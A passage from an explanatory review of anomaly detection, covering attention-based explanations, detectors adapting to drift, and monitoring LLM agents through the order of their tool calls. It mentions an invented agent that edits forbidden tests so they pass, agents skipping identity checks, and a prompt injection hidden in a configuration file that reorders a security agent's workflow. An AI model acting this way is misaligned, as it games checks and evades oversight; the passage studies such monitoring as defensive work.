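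Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with their own experiments, which *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) summarises. On some datasets, a network did about as well when every word had the same weight. Those tasks did not need attention, so they are a poor test of whether it can explain anything. Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the learned weights to a simpler network, which did better with them than without, so the weights contained useful information. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding different weights that lead to the same output does not discredit the originals.

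*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to explain a model's output when saliency methods can estimate how much that output depends on each input. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a modified form of attention in which replacing the weights does change the predictions. According to *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023), it is safe to conclude that attention reflects a model's behaviour to some extent in some circumstances.

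An engineer could test Sentinel directly by changing the weight between ground speed and commanded velocity and checking whether the anomaly score changes. Villaboni and colleagues did not do this, and they left a comparison with SHAP to future work. Until someone runs such a test, their maps are more useful as a source of hypotheses about engine failures than as explanations.

### Do explanations help people?

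Few studies measure whether explanations help people make better decisions. *TSXplain* (2019) asked participants to rate written explanations for 20 series of machine measurements. Most participants found the explanations relevant, meaningful and correct, but a convincing explanation can still lead an operator to make the wrong repair.

*Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) came closer to measuring usefulness. Its method shows an analyst one variable at a time until the analyst can confidently judge whether the anomaly matters. A good explanation needs few variables. However, the evaluation used simulated analysts.

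Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, measured how well people diagnosed robot failures with and without explanations. Participants recruited online watched a simulated robot try to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot failed for one of six reasons, and the participants had to name the cause and choose a solution. They did this for six failures without help, then for twelve more with explanations. Each group received a different kind of explanation. The analysis covered 70 people, with 13 to 15 in each group.

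One group learned only which action had failed, such as finding the object. A second group also learned the context, for example that the object was hidden from view. Two more groups received these explanations along with the robot's last successful action, and a fifth group received no explanation.

Explanations with context helped people name the cause significantly more than explanations of the failed action alone or no explanation. There was weaker evidence that they also helped people choose a solution, compared with no explanation. Adding the last successful action helped too, and explanations with both context and this history seemed to work best.

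Das and colleagues knew what had gone wrong when they wrote these explanations, and the context they included was more or less the cause. The explanation of the failed action was less useful, but it is closer to what most anomaly detectors can provide.

Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the explanations from the robot's state, and tested it on 41 people using failures in a simulated office. People who read its explanations named the cause about as well as those who read handwritten ones, and significantly better than those who had none. The improvement in choosing a solution was not quite statistically significant. The groups were again small, and Das and colleagues had used the same office simulations to choose the best of ten networks. The network can explain only the six causes in its labelled training examples.

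The benefit may also depend on the fault. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), people and a robot filled a shelf together, and the robot explained its failures and asked for help. Whether people resolved a failure depended on its type and on how much the robot explained. Their satisfaction with an explanation also depended on what the robot had told them in earlier rounds, so an operator who has seen the same alarm many times may need less detail than a new operator.

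## How can a detector adapt when normal behaviour changes?

Sometimes a detector raises an alarm because it is outdated. For example, after the parcel robot gets new tyres, the detector may correctly flag a change in torque even though nothing is wrong with the robot.

New tyres, a software update, or a change to an LLM agent's model, prompt or tools can cause sudden drift. Gradual drift builds up slowly; for example, bearing wear could raise the robot's torque slightly every week. In recurring drift, an earlier kind of normal behaviour returns. The robot may carry heavier parcels every December and lighter ones again in January. A detector that replaced its nominal model after each change would have to relearn the December behaviour every year.

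Bearing wear shows why adapting is difficult. Some wear is normal, but at some point it becomes a fault. A detector that never updates will raise false alarms long before that point, while one that always updates will learn to treat the fault as normal.

A detector that is never updated can also miss faults. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2025) gives the example of a ship's motor with new fans that cool it better than the old ones. The motor now runs cooler than the detector expects, so an overheating fault has to raise the temperature by that difference before it starts to look unusual.

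Many organisations retrain their detectors on a schedule, which *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes as common practice in industrial control systems. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (2023) cites earlier work suggesting that organisations lack the tools to detect drift in live systems. A monthly schedule can leave an operator with a month of false alarms. Scheduled retraining can also produce an unreliable model if the training data includes behaviour from both before and after a drift. The alternatives are to update the detector continuously or when the data show signs of drift.

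### A cable robot in the wind

*Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-Based Anomaly Detection for Under-Constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (Garrido, Silva-Muñiz and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector that updates whenever its scores get close to the threshold. The robot holds a small platform in the air with four cables, each wound by its own motor. The platform has to stay still while the robot picks something up or puts it down, so the robot should wait if a gust hits the platform. The motor torques reveal a gust, but they also drift over several hours, probably because of changes in temperature or humidity.

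The detector works as follows:

1. Record the torque of all four motors 100 times a second, and combine every five consecutive samples into a list of 20 numbers.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture to a few seconds of data from a calm period. The mixture describes the data as one or more clusters, each with its own mean and covariance matrix. The Bayesian information criterion determines how many.
3. For each new list, calculate the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster, which here is the square root of the expression that VLA-FAIL uses.
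4. Average this distance over the last second. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds the largest distance in the calibration data.
5. If the average is between 75% and 100% of that threshold, refit the mixture to the most recent data that raised no alarm.

Garrido and colleagues ran 14 tests, most lasting 12 hours, with a fan that blew on the platform at one of three strengths. They compared the detector with a version that skipped step 5 and with a simple limit on the overall strength of the torque signal. The table shows the averages.

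| Detector | Windy time flagged | Calm time correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on signal strength | 29.6% | 60.2% |
| Gaussian mixture, no updates | 100% | 53.8% |
| Gaussian mixture with updates | 100% | 95.4% |

The 100% detection rate without updates is unimpressive because the detector also flagged almost half of the calm time. It flagged 85% of a 12-hour test in which the fan never came on. In a 10-hour test with wind only in the last two hours, it flagged 99.8% of the calm time. With updates, these two figures fell to 0% and 0.3%.

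The updating detector correctly classified an average of 99% of the calm time in 12 of the 14 tests, but only 76.0% in a 20-hour test with wind of varying strength and 72.7% in a three-hour test that alternated between weak and strong wind. Garrido and colleagues attribute the 72.7% to instability after the wind, which delayed the updates. That test had only ten minutes of calm in each half hour, so a slow recovery took up much of the calm time. The third-lowest result, 92.9%, also came from a test with varying wind. Outdoor wind varies too, so these three tests may be a better guide to outdoor use than the average.

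Every anomaly in the experiment began abruptly, when the fan was switched on. The results therefore show that updating can remove false alarms without hiding sudden disturbances, but they provide no evidence about faults that develop slowly.

### How a slow fault becomes normal

Suppose the threshold is 10, so the detector refits its model when the score is between 7.5 and 10. A worn part adds 1 to the score every hour. For simplicity, assume the detector checks once an hour and each refit resets the score to 0.

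| Hour | Distance from the original model | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 7 | None |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | Refit |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | Refit |
| 24 | 24 | 8 | Refit |

After a day, the robot is 24 units from its original behaviour and the detector has raised no alarms. A detector that never updated would have raised one at hour 11. A sudden jump of 12 units would also have caused an alarm, because it exceeds the range that triggers refitting.

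Changing the 75% limit does not solve this problem. A motor that warms up harmlessly could produce exactly the same scores, and refitting would then be the right response. To tell harmless warming from a fault, the detector needs information beyond the scores, such as how quickly faults develop in this machine. Attackers can exploit the same weakness, as *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) demonstrates for detectors that retrain on data that raised no alarm.

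### Correcting an offset

If drift changes only the level of a measurement, the whole model does not need to be refitted. Tveten and Stakkeland studied a combined 162 years of data from 45 ship propulsion motors. Their detector predicts the temperature of a motor's windings from its power, speed, torque and cooling. It raises an alarm if the residual, which is the actual temperature minus the predicted one, is high enough for long enough. On several ships, maintenance changed how the motors were cooled. In one case, the average residual dropped from about 0 to about −7 °C and stayed there.

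The correction subtracts a single number from the residual:

adjusted residual = actual temperature − predicted temperature − offset

Suppose the model predicts 80 °C for a motor that now runs at 73 °C, and a fault heats it by 20 °C to 93 °C. The unadjusted residual is 13 °C. The detector's score rises only when the residual exceeds 15 °C, so the fault does not affect it. With an offset of −7 °C, the adjusted residual is 20 °C and the score rises.

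Tveten and Stakkeland tried two ways to set the offset. One is a moving average of the residuals, in which the weight of each reading halves every eight hours. The other tests for a shift that has lasted at least a day, and when it finds one, the detector sets the offset to the average of nearly seven hours of residuals. Both methods leave out the most recent four hours, so that a developing fault is not mistaken for drift. The delay is based on a real overheating fault that took about two hours from onset to failure.

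The evaluation used real motor data with 1,000 simulated faults added. All the real drifts lowered the temperature, so it also included reversed copies of them to test the case where motors run hotter. The table gives the results for the moving average. The drift test found the same number of faults, with a few more false alarms.

| Drift | Offset | False alarms | Recall | Median time to detection |
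|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooler (real) | No | 4 | 0.931 | 82 minutes |
| Cooler (real) | Yes | 4 | 0.970 | 73 minutes |
| Hotter (reversed) | No | 189 | 0.936 | 65 minutes |
| Hotter (reversed) | Yes | 4 | 0.895 | 72 minutes |

With the real drifts, the offset helped the detector find more faults sooner. With the reversed drifts, it removed nearly all the false alarms but made the detector miss more faults. The detector probably caught more faults without the offset because the uncorrected residuals were already high, so a fault didn't have to raise them as much to trigger an alarm.

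A fixed limit of 130 °C did even better on precision and recall, with no missed faults and at most one false alarm. But its alarm typically came only 15 minutes before the motor failed, compared with 42 to 56 minutes for the detector with an offset. Tveten and Stakkeland add that engineers could not have set the limit that low without detailed knowledge of how the ships had operated.

A single offset cannot correct every drift. If new fans cool a motor well at low speed but badly at full power, the right correction depends on the speed. The simulated faults all developed quickly, heating the motor by 0.62 °C a minute. A fault that developed over several days would become part of the offset.

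### Keeping old patterns

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Park, Chiang and Milani, 2025) presents AnDri, a detector that stores a set of normal patterns and switches them on and off, so it can keep what it learned about last December. Refitting a detector or applying an offset does not preserve that information.

AnDri cuts its training data into short stretches and groups those that are similar in shape and close together in time. The average of each group becomes a pattern. A pattern is active if enough of the recent data resembles it, and the anomaly score of a new stretch is its distance from the nearest active pattern. AnDri stores inactive patterns and can reactivate them without retraining. If the parcel robot's heavy-load pattern is inactive in June, heavy-load torque will raise the score. In December, the pattern will become active again once heavy-load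 torque has occurred often enough.

If no stored pattern fits the recent data, AnDri looks for a new one. It accepts a group of similar stretches only if the group is large enough and differs from all the existing patterns. Until then, the new data get the maximum anomaly score. The size requirement keeps isolated faults out of the model, but a fault that repeats regularly can also form a large enough group. Harmless new behaviour will also look anomalous at first. AnDri can delay scoring slightly to avoid some of these false alarms, but this also delays warnings.

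The evaluation used six datasets, none of them from robots. For each dataset, the table compares AnDri's online version with the best of six other online detectors. Peak F1 is the F1 at the best possible threshold, which an engineer could not find without labels.

| Dataset | AnDri: AUC | Best other: AUC | AnDri: peak F1 | Best other: peak F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
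| Highway traffic | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Cloud server and traffic data | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Air temperature | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Servers, many variables | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Simulated machine, many variables | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

AnDri did well on the four datasets with a single variable, where old patterns return with weekends, holidays and seasons. It did worse on the two with several variables because it scores each variable separately and misses changes in the relationships between them, which is a serious drawback for a robot with dozens of sensors. *CANDI* (2026) was the best or joint best detector on both. It picks out likely false alarms and adapts to them through an add-on module.

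On the air temperature data, where anomalies make up only about 1% of the data, AnDri's AUC was 0.96 but its peak F1 was only 0.27.

### Adjusting the network and the threshold

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Every Ripple*, present DyMETER, which can change a neural network's behaviour for a single reading. It also moves the threshold, since an error that was unusual before a drift may be ordinary afterwards. The system has these steps:

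1. Train an autoencoder on early data and keep its weights as a fixed base.
2. For each new reading, use a small second network to estimate how unfamiliar the reading is.
3. If the reading is familiar, reconstruct it with the fixed autoencoder. If not, a third network calculates changes to the autoencoder's weights for this reading alone, and the changed autoencoder reconstructs it.
4. Calculate an anomaly score from the reconstruction error and the unfamiliarity.
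5. Compare the score with a threshold based on recent scores that counted as normal. If there are signs of drift, discard those scores and collect new ones.

The anomaly score is *R* · exp[*λU*(*r* − *R*)], where *R* is the reconstruction error, *U* the unfamiliarity, *r* a reference error and *λ* a constant. Zhu and colleagues set *λ* to 0.6. With *r* = 1 and *U* = 0.4, an error of 2 gives a score of 1.57, and an error of 0.5 gives 0.56. Large errors therefore count for less when a reading is unfamiliar, which prevents false alarms after a drift.

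But a new kind of fault is also unfamiliar, so the same formula would lower its score, and the third network might adjust the autoencoder to reconstruct the fault well. DyMETER adapts much faster than the cable robot's detector, but it still has no reliable way to distinguish harmless changes from new faults.

Zhu and colleagues tested it against 18 other methods on data streams with known types of drift. Four streams come from an optical sensor that monitors flying insects as the temperature changes, and four consist of images of digits or clothing. The paper distinguishes incremental drift from gradual drift. Incremental drift usually means a steady shift, while gradual drift usually means that the old and new behaviour alternate until the new one takes over. The table shows the AUC.

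| Stream | Drift | DyMETER | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | Abrupt | 0.832 | 0.816 |
| Insects | Incremental | 0.814 | 0.795 |
| Insects | Incremental and gradual | 0.756 | 0.788 |
| Insects | Incremental and recurring | 0.842 | 0.794 |
| Digits | Abrupt and recurring | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Digits | Gradual and recurring | 0.886 | 0.894 |
| Clothing | Abrupt and recurring | 0.858 | 0.806 |
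| Clothing | Gradual and recurring | 0.728 | 0.787 |

DyMETER had the highest AUC on all five streams without gradual drift, but on none of the three with gradual drift. ARCUS, which keeps a pool of networks, had the highest AUC on two of those three. Having separate networks for old and new behaviour may help while the two overlap.

Removing the part that changes the weights lowered the AUC by up to 18.1% on other datasets. The part that sets the threshold raised the AUC by 7.1%, although AUC does not normally depend on the threshold. This gain may come from the adjusted anomaly score, which belongs to the same part. If so, the gain is weak evidence that moving the threshold helps.

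Ordinary retraining added almost nothing in an experiment by Zhu and colleagues. They split one insect data stream into five consecutive parts and compared a detector retrained on each part with the same detector trained only on the first. The average AUC was 0.796 with retraining and 0.795 without it, and retraining made the results slightly worse on the last two parts.

### Safeguards

Tveten and Stakkeland's four-hour delay is one way to reduce the risk that a detector learns to treat a fault as normal. All their reported tests of their offset included it, so the delay's own contribution is unknown.

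A delay works only if it is longer than the time the fault takes to become obvious. With a four-hour delay in the worn-part example, the refit at hour 8 would use data from hour 4. The score would fall to 4 instead of 0, reach 8 again at hour 12 and never pass 10. The detector would raise an alarm only if the delay were more than nine hours, and it would then raise one for a harmless drift too.

Another safeguard is a frozen reference model, a copy of the original detector that never updates. Comparing it with the current model shows how far many small updates have moved the definition of normal. The frozen copy should not raise ordinary alarms, since the cable robot's detector flagged almost half of the calm time without updates. But an engineer could give it a wider limit and have a person inspect the robot when the score exceeds it. In the worn-part example, a limit of 20 would have prompted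 an inspection at hour 21.

DyMETER and CANDI both keep an original model as a base for adaptation, but they do not use it to check whether adaptation has gone too far. Tveten and Stakkeland suggest a similar check, a limit on the size of the offset, but did not test it.

A person can also approve each update. Weiß, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles*, tested this on the software behind four small self-parking vehicles. Their system monitors the processor and memory use of seven programs and runs three statistical tests for drift, which look for changes in the average, the shape of the distribution and the relationships between measurements. If all three detect drift, the system notifies an operator, who reviews recent alarms and decides whether to retrain the detector.

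After a real software update, the tests took about ten minutes to agree, and the detector's F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Retraining raised it to 0.65 on the new data. F1 on the old data stayed at 0.69 because 40% of each training batch came from before the update. Including old data would help with recurring drift, since the detector would still recognise the old behaviour if it returned.

Weiß and colleagues used a simulated operator in this test and supplied the correct labels automatically, so it never made a mistake or missed an alarm. A real operator would, and this is risky because the system by default treats every unconfirmed alarm as false during retraining. This keeps unverified alarms from influencing the detector, but if an operator were too busy to confirm a real fault, retraining would teach the detector to ignore it.

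The operator also needs to know whether a change is harmless before approving it. The three drift tests can show that memory use has changed, but not whether the cause is a planned update or a memory leak. With a record of planned updates and repairs, the operator could check whether the drift began just after one of them.

Some detectors let people correct the model of normal behaviour directly. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a visual inspection system in which quality engineers edit the detector's stored normal examples without retraining it. Such edits should be easier to review than changes to thousands of network weights.

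Even a careful operator will sometimes approve a bad update, so operators should be able to go back to an earlier model. This requires saving each version with its threshold and a record of the data used to build it. If an engineer discovered the worn part on the third day, they could rescore the recorded traces with the model from before the fault to find when the trouble began. None of the five adaptive systems tested here went back to an earlier version of its whole model. AnDri comes closest, since it can reactivate an old pattern, but it has no procedure for removing a pattern that turns out to be a fault.

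## Can tool-call order reveal an LLM agent's unusual behaviour?

An LLM agent's tool calls form an event log, so the methods that find odd sequences of system calls and log messages may also work on agents. However, a conventional program's code determines which calls can follow which, whereas an agent chooses each step as it goes and seldom repeats a whole sequence. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports that 82% of 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, a system that fixes software bugs, followed a sequence of actions that no other run followed. A detector that compared whole sequences would flag most normal runs, so a useful one has to look for shorter patterns.

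### From messages to symbols

The paper's method first reduces each message in a trace to a symbol for the activity it represents. If the message contains a tool call, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise, the software looks for an action tag or a command in a block of code. If it finds neither, it uses the sender and type of the message, such as "user: text". For SWE-agent, the researchers also grouped 175 different commands into a few categories, such as search, edit and execute.

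Take the invented agent from the first section, whose user asked it to fix a bug without changing the tests. Its six tool calls become:

read, test, edit, test, edit, test

The first edit changed the program and the second changed the tests, but both have the same symbol because the symbols leave out the arguments. The symbols also leave out the user's instruction, so from this sequence alone, the forbidden edit looks like a second attempt at fixing the program. Likewise, an agent that emails a customer's records to a stranger produces the same symbols as one that emails them to the customer.

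An engineer could keep more information by using separate symbols for editing tests and editing other files, but would have to think of that distinction in advance, and every extra symbol leaves fewer examples of each transition to learn from. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, instead encodes everything an agent does with only four symbols: explore, execute, plan and verify. This encoding keeps some context, since reading a file counts as verifying if the agent has just written to it and as exploring if the agent has not opened it before.

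### Building a machine from traces

A finite-state machine is a set of states with permitted transitions between them. *Automata from Agent Traces* builds one from the symbols in three steps:

1. Put all the sequences into a prefix tree, in which runs share a branch for as long as they begin the same way.
2. Merge all the points in the tree that follow the same activity.
3. Delete any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

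Suppose the only run is user, search, edit, search, execute. The tree is then a single chain with two separate points for "search", and it permits only that run. Merging the two points creates a loop from search to edit and back, so the resulting machine also permits runs that alternate between searching and editing any number of times.

After the merge, each state records only the last activity, so the machine is practically the same as a table of how often each activity directly follows another. Forrest and colleagues' 1996 database of system-call pairs was similar, but it also stored pairs several steps apart.

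The researchers built machines for 12 datasets, including ones for coding, web browsing, desktop work and customer service. Each machine has one state per symbol plus a starting state, so the machines have between 7 and 43 states. On runs kept out of training, the machines permitted at least 99.7% of the steps on average.

The machines still rejected at least 93% of runs in which the researchers had swapped two neighbouring steps. Deleted steps were harder to detect, and the machines rejected between 61% and 98% of those runs. This is a drawback for safety, because an agent that skips a check leaves a step out of the run. Suppose a customer-service agent has to verify a caller's identity before looking up an order and issuing a refund. If it sometimes looks up several orders after one identity check, lookups will often follow other lookups, and refunds will often follow lookups. A run without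 the identity check can then consist entirely of familiar pairs of steps, as long as some other run began with a lookup.

### Scoring surprise

A permitted transition can still be rare, so the method also scores how improbable each step is. If activity *a* has followed state *q* in *C*(*q*, *a*) of *N*(*q*) cases, and there are *A* symbols, the estimated probability is

*P*(*a* | *q*) = (*C*(*q*, *a*) + 1) / (*N*(*q*) + *A*)

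A step with probability *P* has a surprise of −log₂ *P* bits, so halving the probability adds one bit. Adding one to every count keeps unseen activities from having a probability of zero, which would make their surprise infinite.

Suppose there are five symbols, and a state occurred 100 times in training. The next symbol was "edit" 70 times, "search" 20 times and "execute" 10 times.

| Next activity | Count | Estimated probability | Surprise (bits) |
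|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 70 | 71/105 | 0.56 |
| Search | 20 | 21/105 | 2.32 |
| Execute | 10 | 11/105 | 3.25 |
| Submit | 0 | 1/105 | 6.71 |
| Ask the user | 0 | 1/105 | 6.71 |

A run's score is the average surprise of its steps, which can hide an unprecedented action. If a run visits this state ten times and the agent edits nine times and submits once, the average is 1.18 bits, almost the same as the 1.19 bits for the usual mix of seven edits, two searches and one execution. The researchers therefore also record other values, including the run's highest surprise, which would be 6.71 bits in the first case and 3.25 bits in the second.

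A rare good habit also gets as high a surprise score as an equally rare mistake. Deng analysed 347 runs of a general-purpose agent and found that it verified its work after only 2.1% of execution steps. A model trained on these runs would give such a check a surprise of about 5.6 bits, compared with 0.6 bits for going straight to another execution step. The agent checked its work immediately after an execution step in 20 runs, and all 20 succeeded. That is too few to prove that checking helped, since 92.5% of all runs succeeded, but few engineers would want an alarm whenever an agent checks its work.

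The one-step memory is another weakness. About half of the symbols in the SWE-agent traces stand for plain-text user messages, which the system uses to return the result of each command. Once a result arrives, the machine's state is just "user: text", which doesn't show whether the agent had been editing or searching. Using the last two symbols instead of one lowered the average uncertainty about the next symbol from 1.06 to 0.80 bits, but it did not help to predict failures and slightly lowered the average AUC. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a statistical test for checking whether one step of memory is enough for a given set of traces.

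### Failure is not misbehaviour

*Automata from Agent Traces* also uses the machines to predict whether an agent will fail its task, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.94 across nine datasets. The classifier was trained on runs labelled as successes or failures. It also received the length of the messages and the error rate in each state, so it did not rely on order alone. The next table compares this classifier with the methods that work without these labels.

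| Method | Labels needed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for failed tasks | Success or failure | 0.70–0.94 |
| Classifier for unsafe runs | Safe or unsafe | 0.89 |
| Score combining several departures from the usual pattern | None | 0.75 and 0.65 on two coding datasets |
| Share of steps the machine permits | None | About 0.50 |

An agent can fail a task without doing anything wrong, for instance because the bug was too hard, and it can also succeed by misbehaving. If the agent that edited the tests had been in these datasets, its run could have counted as a success because all 40 tests passed.

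ATBench is the only one of the datasets with safety labels. About half of its 1,000 runs are safe and half unsafe. The AUC of 0.89 is encouraging, especially as a classifier that only counted activities reached 0.55. But achieving that score required labelled examples of unsafe runs, which engineers may not have for a new agent.

Surprise alone is a poor predictor of failure because failing agents often keep taking ordinary actions, such as repeatedly editing and testing code. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to earlier states 55 times on average, compared with 25 times for successful ones. Most of the SWE-agent runs also failed, so a model trained on all of them mainly learns the patterns of failed runs. In one comparison on this dataset, a score based only on average surprise under a Markov chain had an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

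Counting loops works better for coding agents, but it is not a general solution. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs looped more than failed ones.

The researchers also built an early-warning monitor that uses how much a run cycles through the same states and how few different states it visits. On SWE-agent, it raised its alarms after an average of 32% of the run. About 84% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have given an F1 of 0.914, slightly higher than the monitor's 0.904. The monitor's precision was 85.9%, barely above the base rate. With a much stricter limit on cycling, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11% of the failures. This stricter setting could be useful for stopping hopeless runs automatically, since it would save some computing time without interrupting any successful runs.

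Deng looked for short patterns linked to failure and found one that was statistically significant. Runs in which the agent planned, explored and then planned again succeeded 83.3% of the time. That rate is based on 7 failures in 42 runs. Four symbols also allow dozens of possible triples, so one could easily have reached significance by chance.

### One machine for four models

*Automata from Agent Traces* concludes that the order of an agent's actions depends more on the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and loop, than on the model. The researchers ran four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. All four had the same tasks and tools. For each business, a single state machine built from all four models' runs allowed every step that each model took. This matters for detection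 because if every model ordered its actions differently, a company would need a new detector each time it changed models.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the machine was built from runs by all four models. In a fairer test, machines built from one model's runs and tested on another's still permitted between 96% and 99% of the steps on average, which supports the conclusion. Some of this agreement is automatic, though, because a tool's result follows a tool call whichever model made the call.

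Models can also differ in how often they take a permitted step. Deng compared three sizes of Llama model in SWE-agent. Verification made up 26.1% of the largest model's steps, compared with 17.0% for each of the smaller two. Only 40 of the 2,000 runs came from the largest model, so its figure is less certain. On tau2-bench, classifiers trained on one model's failures had an average AUC of 0.88 on that model and 0.79 on the others.

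Both findings can be true, because the harness can determine which actions are possible while the model determines how often each one occurs. After changing the model, an engineer could probably keep the list of permitted transitions but would have to recheck the surprise scores and their threshold.

### Tool levels and learned conditions

Sometimes the order of two steps does not matter. *TraceAegis* gives the example of a clinic's agent that helps a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress. The agent looks up valid symptom keywords, asks a tool which departments to recommend, and then fetches one checklist from orthopaedics and one from psychiatry, in either order. A detector that treated only one order as normal would raise false alarms.

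TraceAegis avoids this by learning from normal runs as follows:

1. Give each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which it occurs in any run. If one run lowers a tool's level, update the other runs that use it, and repeat until nothing changes. Orthopaedics and psychiatry end up on the same level.
2. Split each run into execution units that contain one tool from each level. The example becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry.
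3. Have a language model summarise the conditions for each unit. If patients with knee pain and patients with arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule lists both symptoms as reasons to go there.

To check a new run, the detector splits it in the same way and looks for units that never occurred in training. If it finds none, a language model compares the conditions in the run with those in the rules. For example, if the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run passes the order check but should fail the check on conditions.

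A set of conditions matches the rule if at least one item in the set means the same as an item in the rule, even if the set has extra items. This leniency allows for differences in wording, but an attacker could try to exploit it by adding a harmful request to an otherwise ordinary one.

The researchers tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, they produced 1,300 normal runs and 300 anomalous ones. Half of the anomalous runs had a new and malicious sequence of calls, and the other half had a familiar sequence but the wrong content, such as a recommendation of psychiatry for back pain. The table shows the F1 scores of five language models, first as detectors on their own and then within TraceAegis.

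| Language model | Clinic: alone | Clinic: TraceAegis | Purchasing: alone | Purchasing: TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

TraceAegis improved detection with every model on both agents, though its precision would be lower in ordinary use, where anomalies are much rarer. The choice of model mattered most for content anomalies. On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis found all 150 anomalous sequences with every model, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 runs with the wrong content, depending on the model. Without TraceAegis, GPT-OSS had found only 13 of those 150 runs, so the learned rules supplied important information that it lacked.

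Removing either component lowered the scores, which the researchers measured with the two best models. The figures below match the clinic agent's.

| Version | F1 with GPT-OSS | F1 with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.948 | 0.965 |
| Without learned conditions | 0.892 | 0.908 |
| Without tool levels | 0.499 | 0.756 |

Without the levels, the rules had to describe whole runs instead of short units, and both models did worse than with no help. One rule mixed up visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology, and left out part of the oncology visit.

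The researchers also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in code. The agent normally gathers information, prepares it, analyses the code, checks the result in a running program and writes a report. In one attack, the company's security testers hid instructions in a configuration file, which led the agent to write the report before running the check. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 altered sequences. The paper gives no false positive rate for this test, so it is unclear how many false alarms the company's engineers would have had to investigate.

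A fixed five-stage workflow also suits this method well. If an agent could do its steps in almost any order, most of its tools would be on the same level, and the order check could detect little.

TraceAegis also handles drift poorly, because new runs can add relationships between tools but cannot remove old ones. If the clinic decided that patients with knee pain must see a physiotherapist before an orthopaedic surgeon, TraceAegis would learn the new route but continue to accept the old one. Relationships learned from an anomalous run in the training data would also persist. The simplest remedy would be to rebuild the model from recent runs, but the clinic would have to know when its procedures had changed.

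### Written procedures

When an organisation already has a written procedure, a detector can check the agent against that instead of learning from past runs. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, express procedures in temporal logic, the notation for order and timing introduced earlier. For example, the rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation is

□ (search → ◇ cite)

Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is one minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. If the rules have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a run breaks the rule with weight 2, the score is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67.

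Software can enforce some rules by blocking an action before it happens. For example, if the agent must search before it cites anything, the software can block a citation that comes too early. But it can't confirm a violation of the rule above until the run ends, because an agent that has searched but not yet cited anything may still do so.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial tasks that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. Every model was worst at following the overall order of calls. The table shows four of the models.

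| Model | Order rules followed | Compliance score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 62% | 0.909 | 99% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 69% | 0.874 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15% | 0.735 | 94% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11% | 0.617 | 33% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly always got the right answer but seldom called tools in the prescribed order. A detector trained on its successful runs would therefore treat violations of that order as normal. Written rules flag violations however common they are, but they miss any behaviour that nobody thought to forbid.

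Breaking an order rule does not always matter. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models sometimes make several calls at once when the procedure lists them one after another. In some workflows this only saves time. In others the order is essential, such as when a medical check must come before a prescription, so the people who write the rules have to know which workflows depend on order.

They also have to write the rules, whereas in the artificial tasks a program generated them from a correct run. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models translate an organisation's manual into temporal logic. Because checking the order of tool calls is not enough, the system also adds rules about their arguments. In the paper's example, an agent correctly checks the distance of a business trip before booking a flight, but then tries to book business class without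 the urgent reason that the manual requires. The system tests its translation on example runs, which can expose mistakes but cannot prove that every requirement is correct.

### Predicting a specific danger

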